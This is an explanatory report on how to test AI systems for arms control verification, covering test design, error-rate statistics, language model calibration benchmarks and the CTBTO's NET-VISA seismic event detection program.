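# Where to test AI for arms control verification: weapons materials, computing power, trade controls and human rights

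## What AI-assisted verification is, and why it needs testing

Arms control verification means collecting and analysing information to judge whether the parties to an agreement comply with it, according to *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and VERTIC, a London research centre. Much of this work has been physical and slow. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) gives the example of thirty American inspectors who lived next to a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked each departing truck for the banned SS-20 missile.

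AI-assisted verification gives part of this work to software trained on examples. One program might pick out aircraft in satellite images, another might detect an odd pattern in sensor readings, and a language model might read thousands of declarations and shipping papers. It is most appealing where inspectors cannot go, or where there is more material than the available people can read. Governments can find out whether the software is good enough by testing it on cases with known answers before anything depends on its results.

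### Monitoring, verification, attribution and political judgement

Monitoring means collecting observations, such as satellite photographs, seismic traces or footage from a camera at a factory gate. Verification means weighing those observations, along with other evidence, against the terms of an agreement. Attribution means establishing who was responsible for an act, and it can remain unresolved long after the act is beyond doubt. For example, chemists may show that a nerve agent killed people in a town but be unable to say who released it. Finally, a government makes a political judgement about whether to treat what it has learned as a breach and what to do about it.

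*Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reconstructs a Cold War dispute that shows how much monitoring, verification, attribution and politics can differ. In the early 1980s, US monitoring detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Verification meant concluding that the radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. Attribution took no effort, since the radar stood on Soviet soil. The political dispute lasted years, and sharper photographs would have done little to shorten it, because the two sides disagreed about the radar's purpose and the treaty's terms. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, and offered its own definition of the country's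 edge. The United States raised the matter in the treaty's consultative commission in 1983 and in a State Department report the next year, shortly after President Reagan had announced a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty. Podvig and Woolf doubt that the radar had much military value, and they note that the accusation helped the administration answer critics of its own programme. The Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation.

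Governments also decide how much certainty they need. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both figures reflected how much doubt each government would accept rather than seismology. UNIDIR and VERTIC regard complete certainty as unattainable and unnecessary. Their standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. A trial can measure whether an AI system meets such a standard, but the parties have to negotiate how strict it should be.

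Who does the checking varies. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements and found that in two-party treaties the parties almost always inspect each other, in 58 of 61 cases. Treaties with many members often bring in a standing organisation:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites to confirm that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.
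- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks declarations and inspects facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
- The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which still works through a preparatory commission because its treaty has not entered into force, runs a worldwide network of stations that pick up signs of nuclear explosions.
- The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate.

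Even where such a body exists, the member states are ultimately responsible for assessing compliance, according to a panel of government experts that reported to the United Nations (2007).

### From declaration to finding

Under a hypothetical treaty limiting heavy bombers, one party declares that it has 40 at a certain air base. An analyst or a program counts 43 aircraft in a satellite photograph of the base. This mismatch is a flag, a signal that someone should look closer. The three extra aircraft may be decoys, transports with a similar outline, or bombers that are there for repair and that the declaration lists elsewhere. Often the quickest way to find out is to ask, and arms control treaties commonly set up a commission for such questions. If the answer is unsatisfactory, an inspection may follow. No one reaches a finding until this process is complete. The framework in UNIDIR and VERTIC's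 handbook has the same elements in general form, from declarations and cross-checking through monitoring and inspection to clarification and, in the hardest cases, a challenge inspection, which one party demands at a site it suspects.

AI can be used at almost every step of this process. Software can compare a new declaration with last year's or with trade statistics. It can select which of several thousand images need attention, count the aircraft in them, and rank the resulting flags by urgency. During the follow-up, a language model can compile a file of past declarations and explanations that would otherwise take an analyst days. The danger is that an early mistake may look well supported by the time a person first sees it, for example if one program has ranked a miscount as urgent and another has compiled a file on it.

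Human follow-up is also the step that politics can most easily block. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand challenge inspections, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), none has ever taken place. When nobody can follow up on what the software flags, its count is the best evidence available, whatever its quality.

A further difficulty with starting from a declaration is that inspectors have no list to work from when they check whether it is complete. They can check that it is correct by confirming that the base holds 40 bombers, but they must also check that there is no second, secret base. The IAEA learned the importance of completeness in 1991, when Iraq's clandestine weapons programme was discovered. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agency's safeguards had in practice concentrated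 on declared material in declared facilities. Its member states responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a standard agreement that widened both what states must report and where inspectors may go. AI looks most useful for finding undeclared sites, because the area to search is so large, but tests of this use are also the hardest to build, because there are few confirmed examples of hidden facilities.

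### How much rests on the machine

Two systems that do the same job may carry very different weight, depending on what people do with the output.

In the lightest role, sorting, the software arranges material for analysts, who read it and draw their own conclusions. The need for this dates back to at least 2007, when the United Nations panel described the amount and uneven quality of open information as a challenge. Ranking an unimportant document too high only wastes an analyst's time, but if the software ranks an important one too low, nobody may ever open it. An agency can guard against this by having people read a random sample of the documents ranked lowest.

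In a reviewed assessment, the system goes further and states a conclusion, such as "three more bombers than declared", which a person with access to the same evidence accepts or rejects. This safeguard depends on the reviewer's time, skill and freedom to disagree. An agency that brings in AI because it has too few analysts will also have too few reviewers.

The role that places the most weight on AI might be called a sealed answer. The parties accept the system's output without seeing the data behind it, because the data are too secret to share. A precedent without AI is the Trilateral Initiative, on which the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked between 1996 and 2002. It developed measuring equipment with an "information barrier". As Mayhew and colleagues describe it, inspectors could confirm key characteristics of weapons-grade material while the sensitive measurements stayed hidden.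 The initiative lost political momentum before it resolved how to authenticate the equipment, that is, how each side could be sure the device did what it was supposed to do.

An article in Lawfare argues that software can protect secrets better than human inspectors can. People remember what they see, whereas programmers can write code that keeps and transmits only the required result, and every party can examine that code down to the byte. This argument is persuasive for a short program but applies poorly to a large neural network, because nobody can yet work out how one will behave from its billions of numerical settings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that an AI system trusted by both sides could one day check complex claims while revealing nothing else, if the technology develops favourably. Such a system would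 also depart from the practice that Chennery and colleagues found in two-party treaties, where each side does its own checking. This matters for choosing a first trial, because a person downstream might still catch errors in sorting or in a reviewed assessment, but nobody would be in a position to catch errors in a sealed answer.

### Using AI to verify, and verifying AI

AI can be used to check agreements about missiles, chemicals or trade. A separate discussion, which uses almost the same vocabulary, is about how to check agreements on AI itself. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) defines verification in this second sense, as the ability to attest to claims about AI systems, such as the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer applied, or the amount of computing power involved. Scher and Thiergart likewise ask how states could locate each other's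 AI chips, confirm that a known data centre is not running a large training job, and make sure that the model being evaluated is the real one. Many of their answers need no AI, such as having inspectors count chips and install security cameras.

When states track compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, AI can be both the subject of the agreement and a tool for verifying it. Suppose two states agree to declare every training run above a certain size. The monitoring body could use an AI model to check chip inventories, electricity use and satellite images for signs of undeclared runs. Daley adds that AI can help the evader, for example when more efficient training methods let a developer reach a dangerous capability while staying under the agreed threshold.

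He sees a further problem in the overlap, because the analysis that exposes a forbidden training run can also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are. A state that fears this will hand over less data, which raises doubt about its compliance and leads the other side to ask for more access. On this argument, a technically better monitor can make an agreement harder to reach, so tests need to cover what else the system reveals as well as its accuracy.

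### Why the question is pressing in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor. Signed in 2010, it capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and backed the cap with data exchanges, notifications and on-site inspections. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. In February 2026, the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* reported no active negotiations on new limits. The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without consensus on an outcome document, according to Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

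If inspectors are unwelcome, states can still observe each other remotely. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* sets out an interim agreement that would keep New START's limits and rely on satellites, with each side making its forces easier to see, for instance by opening missile silos as a satellite passes over. AI would help to detect, classify and count nuclear bombers in the images. The paper acknowledges that satellites could count the warheads a state displays but could not tell real ones from decoys. The case for AI is strongest at sites nobody can visit, where nobody can check whether it was right, and this problem bears directly on testing.

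In his September 2025 address to the UN General Assembly, President Trump pledged that the United States would pioneer an AI-driven verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, according to The National's *Trump lambasts friend and foe alike in UN address*. The convention is the arms control treaty with the least verification machinery to build on.

### The price of being wrong

An untested system can fail by missing a violation. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, though a violation that everyone missed would not be on record. Their weaker predecessors did fail, and Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while under inspection. False reassurance can do more harm than acknowledged uncertainty. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a cheating state may use the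 verification system to claim a "clean bill of health", and an all-clear from impressive software would strengthen that claim.

The opposite failure is a false accusation, and Iraq is again an example. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded on the charge that the country still held weapons of mass destruction, but later searches found no stockpiles. Less serious false accusations also do damage. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from the collapse of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019 that compliance disputes tend to harden into fixed positions once they become public. An agency that raises a false alarm may find it hard to take back, and each false alarm makes the next alarm easier to dismiss. The tolerable number of errors of either kind depends on the task and on how rare real violations are.

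The United Nations panel counted export controls, arms embargoes and sanctions within a broadened idea of verification. The jobs on which an AI system could first prove itself range as widely, and one of them, the documenting of human rights abuses, lies outside arms control altogether but calls for much the same handling of images, testimony and contested evidence:

- telling nuclear explosions from earthquakes and other events, and finding radioactive sources;
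- watching nuclear sites and counting missiles and warheads;
- checking the chemical industry and investigating alleged chemical weapons;
- looking for signs of biological weapons work in laboratories with legitimate uses;
- locating AI chips and establishing what data centres do with them;
- screening export licences for goods with both civilian and military uses;
- tracing ships and companies that evade sanctions;
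- documenting human rights abuses.

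## How to choose a test task and what counts as passing

Most choices of a test task involve a tradeoff between how closely the task matches the real problem and how fully the answers can be scored. An agency that wants to know whether a program can find undeclared missile sites could run it on satellite images of a secretive country, but if the program flags nothing, nobody can tell whether it missed a site or there was none to find. If the agency instead uses a country whose missile sites are all publicly known, it can score every answer, but the problem is easier than the one it cares about.

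### What makes a task suitable

An agency can only score a system if it has ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what happened. If the answer key is an analyst's reading of the same photograph the software was given, the trial measures how often the software agrees with the analyst, including when the analyst is wrong. The agency also needs enough cases, and examples of violations are much harder to find than examples of innocent activity. Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating under the strongest nuclear verification systems. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states have broken the Biological Weapons Convention. But the convention has no formal verification, so there is no series of inspected cases to use in a test.

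Violators hide what they do, so a good test task includes a realistic adversary who has the motive and means to deceive the system and who will try something else when a trick fails. The task should also resemble the work the agency plans to use the system for, including innocent objects that look like violations. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, and Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* points out that the two had an identical first stage. A program that can tell missiles from lorries may still be unable to tell an SS-20 from an SS-25.

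A mistake during the trial should waste no more than an hour of an analyst's time, and should not cause a diplomatic incident or lead to someone's detention. The testers also need lawful access to the data, which is easy to get for commercial satellite images but hard to get for inspection reports or company records. They need the consent of those they examine, or a good reason to go without it. If a state learns that a rival has tried out software on its declarations without asking, it may submit less detailed declarations the next year.

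The access that states grant varies widely between agreements. *Trust but Quantify*, by Wan, Miars and colleagues, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100, giving most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I, a US-Soviet treaty of 1991, scored 58.7 and New START 56.8, compared with 18.8 for the Biological Weapons Convention. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the ranking is more meaningful than the exact scores. They attribute the high scores to political symmetry, because Washington and Moscow had equal reason and equal ability to demand rigorous checks of each other. The richest inspection records therefore concern the United States and Russia, and both governments would have to agree to a trial.

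No task has all these properties, partly because some of them conflict. Ground truth is easiest to get when the testers set up the case themselves or when it has a natural cause. The OPCW knows what is in the samples it sends to test laboratories, and seismologists have catalogues full of earthquakes, but nobody in either case is trying to escape detection. Successful cheating goes unrecorded, so collections of real violations contain only those that somebody caught. Testing a system on them can greatly overstate how well it detects violations. If 100 violations took place and inspectors discovered 40, a program that finds 38 of those 40 appears to have a detection probability of 95%. If it would have found only 12 of the other 60, the true figure is 50%.

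Relying on consent also makes a trial less realistic, because a state that volunteers probably has little to hide and knows it is being watched. Mistakes do the least harm on practice material, but that material is also the least like a real dispute.

A missing adversary is the easiest of these gaps to fill. An agency can pay people to play the cheat in a task whose correct answers are known, but it cannot produce those answers for a case in which a real cheat was never caught. This is a reason to start with well-documented tasks and make them harder, rather than start with the most realistic task and hope to score it later.

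### Error rates when violations are rare

The parties have to define what the system should find, and how soon, before anyone can count its errors. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, describes the IAEA's core purpose as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. A test should therefore set both a minimum quantity and a deadline. Finding a missing gram, or finding a missing tonne two years late, would not meet that purpose.

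With the violation defined, four numbers describe performance:

- Detection probability (d) = violations flagged ÷ all violations
- False alarm rate (f) = innocent cases flagged ÷ all innocent cases
- Base rate (b) = violations ÷ all cases
- Precision = violations flagged ÷ all cases flagged

The first two describe the system on a given kind of case. Precision also depends on how common violations are:

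Precision = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a system with a detection probability of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1% checks 10,000 sites, of which 10 are in violation. It will flag about 9.5 of the 10 violations and 1% of the 9,990 innocent sites, or about 100. Only 9.5 of the roughly 109 flags are real, so precision is just under 9%. If 1,000 of the sites were in violation, the same system would have a precision of 91%.

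Catching all ten violations would raise precision to only 9.1%. Precision would reach 49% if the false alarm rate fell from 1% to 0.1%. Developers who want to improve a system for rare violations should therefore usually reduce false alarms first, provided that detection does not get worse.

Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a system classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. The system in the example classifies 99.0% of the sites correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.9%.

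Whether 9% is good enough depends on how people use the flags. It is good enough for sorting, because analysts can look closely at 109 sites instead of 10,000 and still find nearly all the violations. But if the parties had agreed to accept the output as a sealed answer, ten out of eleven accusations would be false.

A second check can greatly improve precision if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose reviewers examine the 109 flags with the same detection and false-alarm rates as the software, 95% and 1%. They would confirm about nine real violations and one false one, for a precision of 90%, if their errors are independent of the software's. But a decoy that fools the software because it looks exactly like a bomber from above will probably also fool a person looking at the same picture. Different evidence, such as a radar image or an inspector's visit, is therefore worth more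 than a second opinion on the same picture.

Most systems score each case and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also raises more false alarms, so a developer can reach any detection probability by accepting enough false alarms. Some researchers avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUC, a single number that summarises performance across all thresholds. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of software that looks for unusual events in surveillance video, concludes that such figures reflect how researchers set up the benchmark and do not show whether a system is ready for use. It recommends reporting results across several datasets and at a stated threshold. Verification trials should do the same, using a threshold that is fixed before the trial and that the agency will use afterwards.

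### How many cases are enough

A perfect score on a small trial proves little. A system that detects 90% of violations has an 81% chance of catching two in a row (0.9 × 0.9), but only about a 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9 to the 29th power). If a system catches 29 out of 29, either its detection probability is at least 90% or the testers have seen something that would happen less than one time in twenty. Statisticians say that such a trial supports a detection probability of at least 90% at 95% confidence. A trial with 28 violations would be slightly too small, because the chance of catching them all would be 5.2%, above the 5% limit.

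False alarms work the same way. A system that wrongly flags 1% of innocent cases has a 4.95% chance of getting through 299 of them without a flag, so 299 clean results support a false alarm rate of at most 1%. In general, the number of cases required for a trial without errors is

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r)

rounded up, where r is the error rate that the testers want to rule out. A handy approximation is 3 ÷ r. To support a detection probability of 95%, testers need 59 violations without a miss. To support a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they need 2,995 innocent cases without a flag.

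Baker reports that the strongest nuclear verification systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation. If there were three such attempts, this perfect record supports only the claim that the detection probability is at least 37%. Likewise, a system that passes the test with 299 innocent cases could still have the worked example's 1% false alarm rate, and so a precision of 9%.

The 29-case test can also easily fail a good system. One that detects 95% of violations has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. A fairer design uses more cases and allows some errors. With 46 violations, a system may miss one and still support the claim that it detects at least 90% of them. With 473 innocent cases, it may raise one false alarm and still support the claim that its false alarm rate is at most 1%. Testers have to set the permitted number of errors in advance and count every attempt.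 If twenty developers each enter a system that detects exactly 90% of violations, there is a 62% chance that at least one passes the 29-case test by luck.

This arithmetic assumes the cases are independent. Twenty-nine photographs of one camouflaged launcher are closer to one case than to 29, because a program that detects the launcher in one will probably detect it in all of them. For a rough correction, suppose the testers have 300 photographs, ten from each of 30 innocent sites, and errors on photographs of the same site have a correlation of 0.5. Survey statisticians would divide 300 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, which gives the equivalent of about 55 independent cases. A test with no false alarms then supports a false alarm rate of at most about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent cases would support.

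The cases must also resemble those the system will meet in use. If all the planted violations are crude, the trial measures only how well the system detects crude violations, and adding more of them only makes that measurement more certain. If the innocent cases are mostly empty fields, the trial will understate the false alarm rate at places such as an airfield full of transport planes. Testers can reduce the problem by listing the kinds of violation and look-alike that matter and testing each separately. But showing 90% detection for each of five kinds of violation takes 145 cases without a miss, and even then the results hold only for the kinds on the list.

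### Five forms of test

Agencies can obtain such cases in several ways, which differ mainly in who supplies the answers and who does the cheating.

| Form of test | Source of the answers | Who cheats | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of settled past cases | Later findings, admissions, archives | Real violators who were caught | Cheap first screening | Undiscovered violations are absent |
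| Seeded test | The testers' list of planted cases | The testers | Measuring detection probability | Planted cases may be too easy |
| Parallel running | The existing process | Any real violators at the time | Measuring false alarms and workload | Few violations |
| Red-team exercise | The red team's log | People trying to beat the system | Finding weaknesses | Depends on the team's skill and budget |
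| Field exercise | The organisers' script | Role-players at a real site | Testing equipment and access | Very few cases |

In a replay, testers give the system the evidence available on a past date and compare its answer with what came out later. The Krasnoyarsk radar would be a candidate, since the Soviet Union eventually admitted the violation. Testers must remove every trace of the outcome, which is manageable for a program that only analyzes images but much harder for a language model, whose training data may include the Soviet admission.

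In a seeded test, the agency might alter 59 out of 6,000 trade declarations and return them to the ordinary queue. Neither the system nor its operators receive warning, so the trial also tests whether tired reviewers dismiss correct flags. Someone outside the process has to keep a list of the altered declarations and stop them from reaching a foreign ministry. A few of the other 5,941 declarations may contain real violations, so testers should investigate a surprising flag before counting it as a false alarm.

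In parallel running, the AI system works beside the existing process, but only the existing process makes decisions. The data and the base rate are real, so violations are scarce. At 10 violations in 10,000 cases a year, an agency would need three years to collect 29, even if it found every one. It also learns nothing directly about violations that both the staff and the software miss. A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake gives a rough estimate of how many there are. If the staff find eight violations, the software finds six, and four are on both lists, the estimated total is 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12. The two lists together contain ten, so about two remain undiscovered. The estimate is too low if the same violations are hard for both to find, as well-concealed ones would be.

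A red team is a group that plays the cheating party. It might begin with only public information about the system and later receive the technical details, as a state with good spies would. The percentage of attempts that succeed is not very informative, because a trick that works once will often work again. The agency learns more from how much time, money and expertise the trick required, and from whether a government could carry it out on the scale of a real weapons programme.

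Field exercises test equipment and people at a real site. Panda recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union held two Joint Verification Experiments, the first at the Nevada Test Site. Such exercises can reveal problems that no collection of stored data would, such as a sensor that fails in the heat, host security officers who will not let a laptop through the gate, or a rule that the two sides read differently. However, one or two exercises cannot establish an error rate.

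A seeded test is usually the most practical of the five for getting dozens of violations and hundreds of innocent cases with known answers. It makes sense as the core of a trial, with a replay beforehand to weed out weak systems and a red team afterwards to attack the ones that pass.

### Further requirements for language models

A reviewer can check a program's count of aircraft against the photograph, but a language model writes prose in which errors can be as fluent as correct statements. *Generative AI and WMD Nonproliferation* (Bajema, 2024), a primer for diplomats, lists hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), biased data and poor explainability among generative AI's fundamental design flaws. Models have improved a lot since then, but a trial still has to cover four things that a count of hits and false alarms can leave out.

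A model's stated confidence should be calibrated, so that about 90 of every 100 findings it labels 90% certain are right. If only 70 are right, a reviewer who trusts the label will expect 10 errors and get 30. Testers can check calibration by grouping findings by stated confidence and comparing each group with the ground truth.

Each statement should also cite a specific document and passage that a reviewer can open. Testers have to check separately that the source exists and that it supports the statement, because a real document can be cited for a claim it does not contain. The sample sizes above also apply to citations. If reviewers check 59 randomly chosen citations and find no errors, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the citations are sound.

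Repeatable answers matter because a state facing an accusation would ask for another run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file may yield "consistent with the declaration" on one run and "suspicious" on the next. Testers can submit each file ten times, shuffle the documents, reword the question, and count how often the conclusion changes, though a stable conclusion may still be wrong.

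Finally, a model should answer "unknown" when the evidence does not settle the matter. In published results, leading models differ on this more than one might expect. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), has 6,000 questions on 42 topics drawn from academic and industry sources. The company's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it cannot give the right answer, rather than how often it is wrong overall.

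The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the undated entry from the running results in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. "Effort" is a setting for how long a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Effort | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
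| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | High | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | Medium | 4% | Running results |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | High | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | Maximum | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Maximum | 59% | November 2026 |

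In the table, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed almost three times as often at high effort as at medium effort, so a trial's result holds only for the settings the testers used. A successful trial also doesn't cover any automatic update an agency later accepts. OpenAI's newer Astra model guessed more than its predecessor, although it scored higher on the company's overall index.

A low rate is not enough by itself, since a model that answered "unknown" to everything would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of 8%, lower than Carbon's at high effort. Testers need to consider the rate together with the share of correct answers. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort leads the running results for correct answers, with 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, more than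 half of the 21% it did not get right. Carbon at high effort answered 58% correctly and fewer than 5% wrongly.

Fable's 21 additional points of correct answers thus come with about 7 additional points of wrong ones. This is a clear gain on the net score, where one wrong answer cancels one right answer. But an agency should prefer Carbon if it considers a false statement in a compliance file more than about three times as harmful as a useful answer is valuable. The parties would have to agree on this ratio before the trial, much as they have to agree on a tolerable number of false alarms.

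Testers can also check whether models have memorised the answers by comparing their scores on public and private questions. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October, it removed the questions it had made public. Across 86 models, it found an average difference of only 0.2 points between net scores on public and private questions, which suggests that memorisation had little effect. Testers who replay past cases could make the same comparison between famous disputes and ones that never reached the newspapers, and they may well find a larger gap.

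AA-Omniscience measures recall of general facts in subjects ranging from law and health to software engineering. In verification work, a model would have the relevant documents, and its rate of guessing might be quite different. To measure that rate, testers can take files with a known answer and remove the decisive document from some of them. The correct response to those files is "unknown", and any other conclusion counts as an error even if it matches what happened.

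## Nuclear explosions and radioactive sources

Instruments can record signals from earthquakes, mine blasts and radioactive materials, and testers can often establish the source from other evidence. Trials in this field can therefore draw on many cases with known answers, though nearly all of them have innocent causes.

### How a tremor becomes an event

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, so verifying compliance means checking that none has taken place anywhere. The treaty needs nine more ratifications to enter into force, according to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO’s Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, but its monitoring network is already running. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) puts the planned network at 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, and the organisation had certified 293 of the stations by the end of 2025. Seismic stations measure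 ground motion, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound in the air too low for people to hear. Radionuclide stations collect radioactive particles, and some also collect gases.

Recordings from the seismic and sound stations go to the International Data Centre in Vienna. Software there first compares the strength of each signal over a short period with its average over a longer one. When the ratio passes a threshold, the software records an "arrival", with its time, strength and direction. The next step, association, is to work out which arrivals at different stations came from the same event. Arora, Russell and Sudderth (2013) explain in *NET-VISA* that this is difficult because thousands of arrivals come in every day and as many as 90% are false.

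*Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes how the centre's older program for this, Global Association, divides the Earth's surface into a grid. For each cell, the program assumes that an event there caused an arrival at the nearest station, predicts when the waves would reach other stations, and looks for matching arrivals. If enough of them match, it lists an event. Human analysts then have to correct many errors in the list. Arora and colleagues found that the automatic system missed nearly a third of events and that about half of those it reported were spurious.

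Verification also requires working out what caused each event. An explosion pushes outward in all directions, while an earthquake is a slip along a fault, so the two produce different mixtures of waves. The difference can be hard to see in a weak signal. In 1963, as Daley recounts, seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and the treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests. Only radioactive particles or gases can confirm that an explosion was nuclear, but xenon from civilian nuclear facilities complicates that evidence.

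Developers have used machine learning at each stage, to detect arrivals, associate them and classify events. *Implementation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Seismic Events Classification* (2025), for example, compares seven algorithms for separating earthquakes, explosions and mining events. Association has the longest record of testing.

### NET-VISA against the older system

NET-VISA is a program that searches for the set of events that best explains all the arrivals. It relies on Bayes' rule:

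P(events | arrivals) ∝ P(events) × P(arrivals | events)

P(events) is the probability of those events before anyone looks at the data, based on where and how often earthquakes happen. P(arrivals | events) is the probability that those events would produce the recorded arrivals and none at the other stations. If a station in Norway should have detected an event but recorded nothing, the event becomes less likely. Global Association ignores silent stations.

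A model that assigns higher probability to places with past earthquakes might miss a bomb test in a quiet region. Arora and colleagues therefore spread 0.1% of the location probability evenly over the globe, so that no place is ruled out. NET-VISA scores events on a logarithmic scale, where anything above zero is more likely to be real than not. Location hardly matters for a strong signal: North Korea's 2013 test scored 821.5, and the term for its location was only −12.7. It can matter more for faint events. Arora and colleagues describe one near New Zealand that scored 13.3 on the evidence of three stations. With the same evidence for a location 500 times less likely under the model, the score would have been about 7. An event that scored 6 at the original location would have scored below zero at the less likely one and been left off the list.

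The developers compared the two programs on seven days of data that they had kept out of training, using the analysts' list of 832 events as the answer key.

| Magnitude | Events on the analysts' list | Share Global Association found | Share NET-VISA found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 88.9% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 66.5% | 88.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 86.6% | 92.1% |
| Unknown | 74 | 64.9% | 83.8% |
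| All | 832 | 69.7% | 88.5% |

The number of missed events fell by around 60%, from about 252 to 96, without an increase in false events. NET-VISA had a slight advantage because it used the network's auxiliary stations more freely.

The analysts' list was a poor reference for checking detections of small events. In the continental United States, where a denser network provides an independent record, NET-VISA found roughly half of the events between magnitude 3 and 4.5, while the analysts' list contained only 7%. Testers who relied on the analysts' list alone would have counted the additional events NET-VISA found as false alarms.

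The data centre has run the two programs in parallel since July 2017. Since January 2018, all its analysts have looked at NET-VISA's additional events after working through Global Association's list. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA's list included 86% of the events in the final reviewed bulletin, compared with 70% for Global Association. But 53% of NET-VISA's events matched nothing in the bulletin, hardly better than the older program's 56%. Analysts who start from NET-VISA's list would have fewer events to add by hand, but they would still have to discard more than half of the list.

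Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues (2023) later had an analyst review NET-VISA's output in a configuration that matched the full operational system. In 2025, 16 years after the project began, the expert working group of CTBTO's member states approved NET-VISA's list as the new starting point for analysts, according to CTBTO. The approval allowed the switch but did not put it into effect.

The approved version of NET-VISA also updates its starting probabilities, or priors, less often. NET-VISA used to update many of them every week from the previous 60 days of analysts' results, so the version in use could differ slightly from the one tested. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes priors based on five to ten years of data and kept for a year or longer. Testers can then examine the same settings that analysts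 will use. However, fixed priors may go out of date when the network changes, as it did with the repair of an underwater station (CTBTO, *HA08 North repaired*, 2026).

### Filtering out false events

*Expert-Guided Class-Conditional Goodness-of-Fit Scores for Interpretable Classification with Informative Missingness* (Cohen, Steinberg and colleagues, 2026) addresses the false events that take up so much of the analysts' time. Its dataset contains 587,407 events from the centre's earliest automatic list, covering 2013 to 2023. More than 58% had no match in the list that analysts had checked. For each event, a physical model estimates which of 45 seismic stations should have detected it, when, and how strongly. A simple classifier then assesses how well the recordings fit those estimates.

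The researchers reserved the last year, with 61,658 events, for testing. They set the threshold so that each classifier kept 95% of the real events. A basic classifier without the physical model rejected 30% of the false events. Adding the model raised this to 59%. A random forest, which combines many decision trees and is harder to interpret, reached 72%.

If real events were as common in the test year as in the whole dataset, the simple classifier would spare analysts about 21,000 false events but discard about 1,300 real ones, any of which could be a nuclear explosion the network is meant to detect. It is therefore safer to use the classifier to choose which events analysts review first than to delete events. Cohen and colleagues kept location out of the final decision, although it might have improved the predictions, because a cheat could exploit a rule that treats events in some places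 as less credible.

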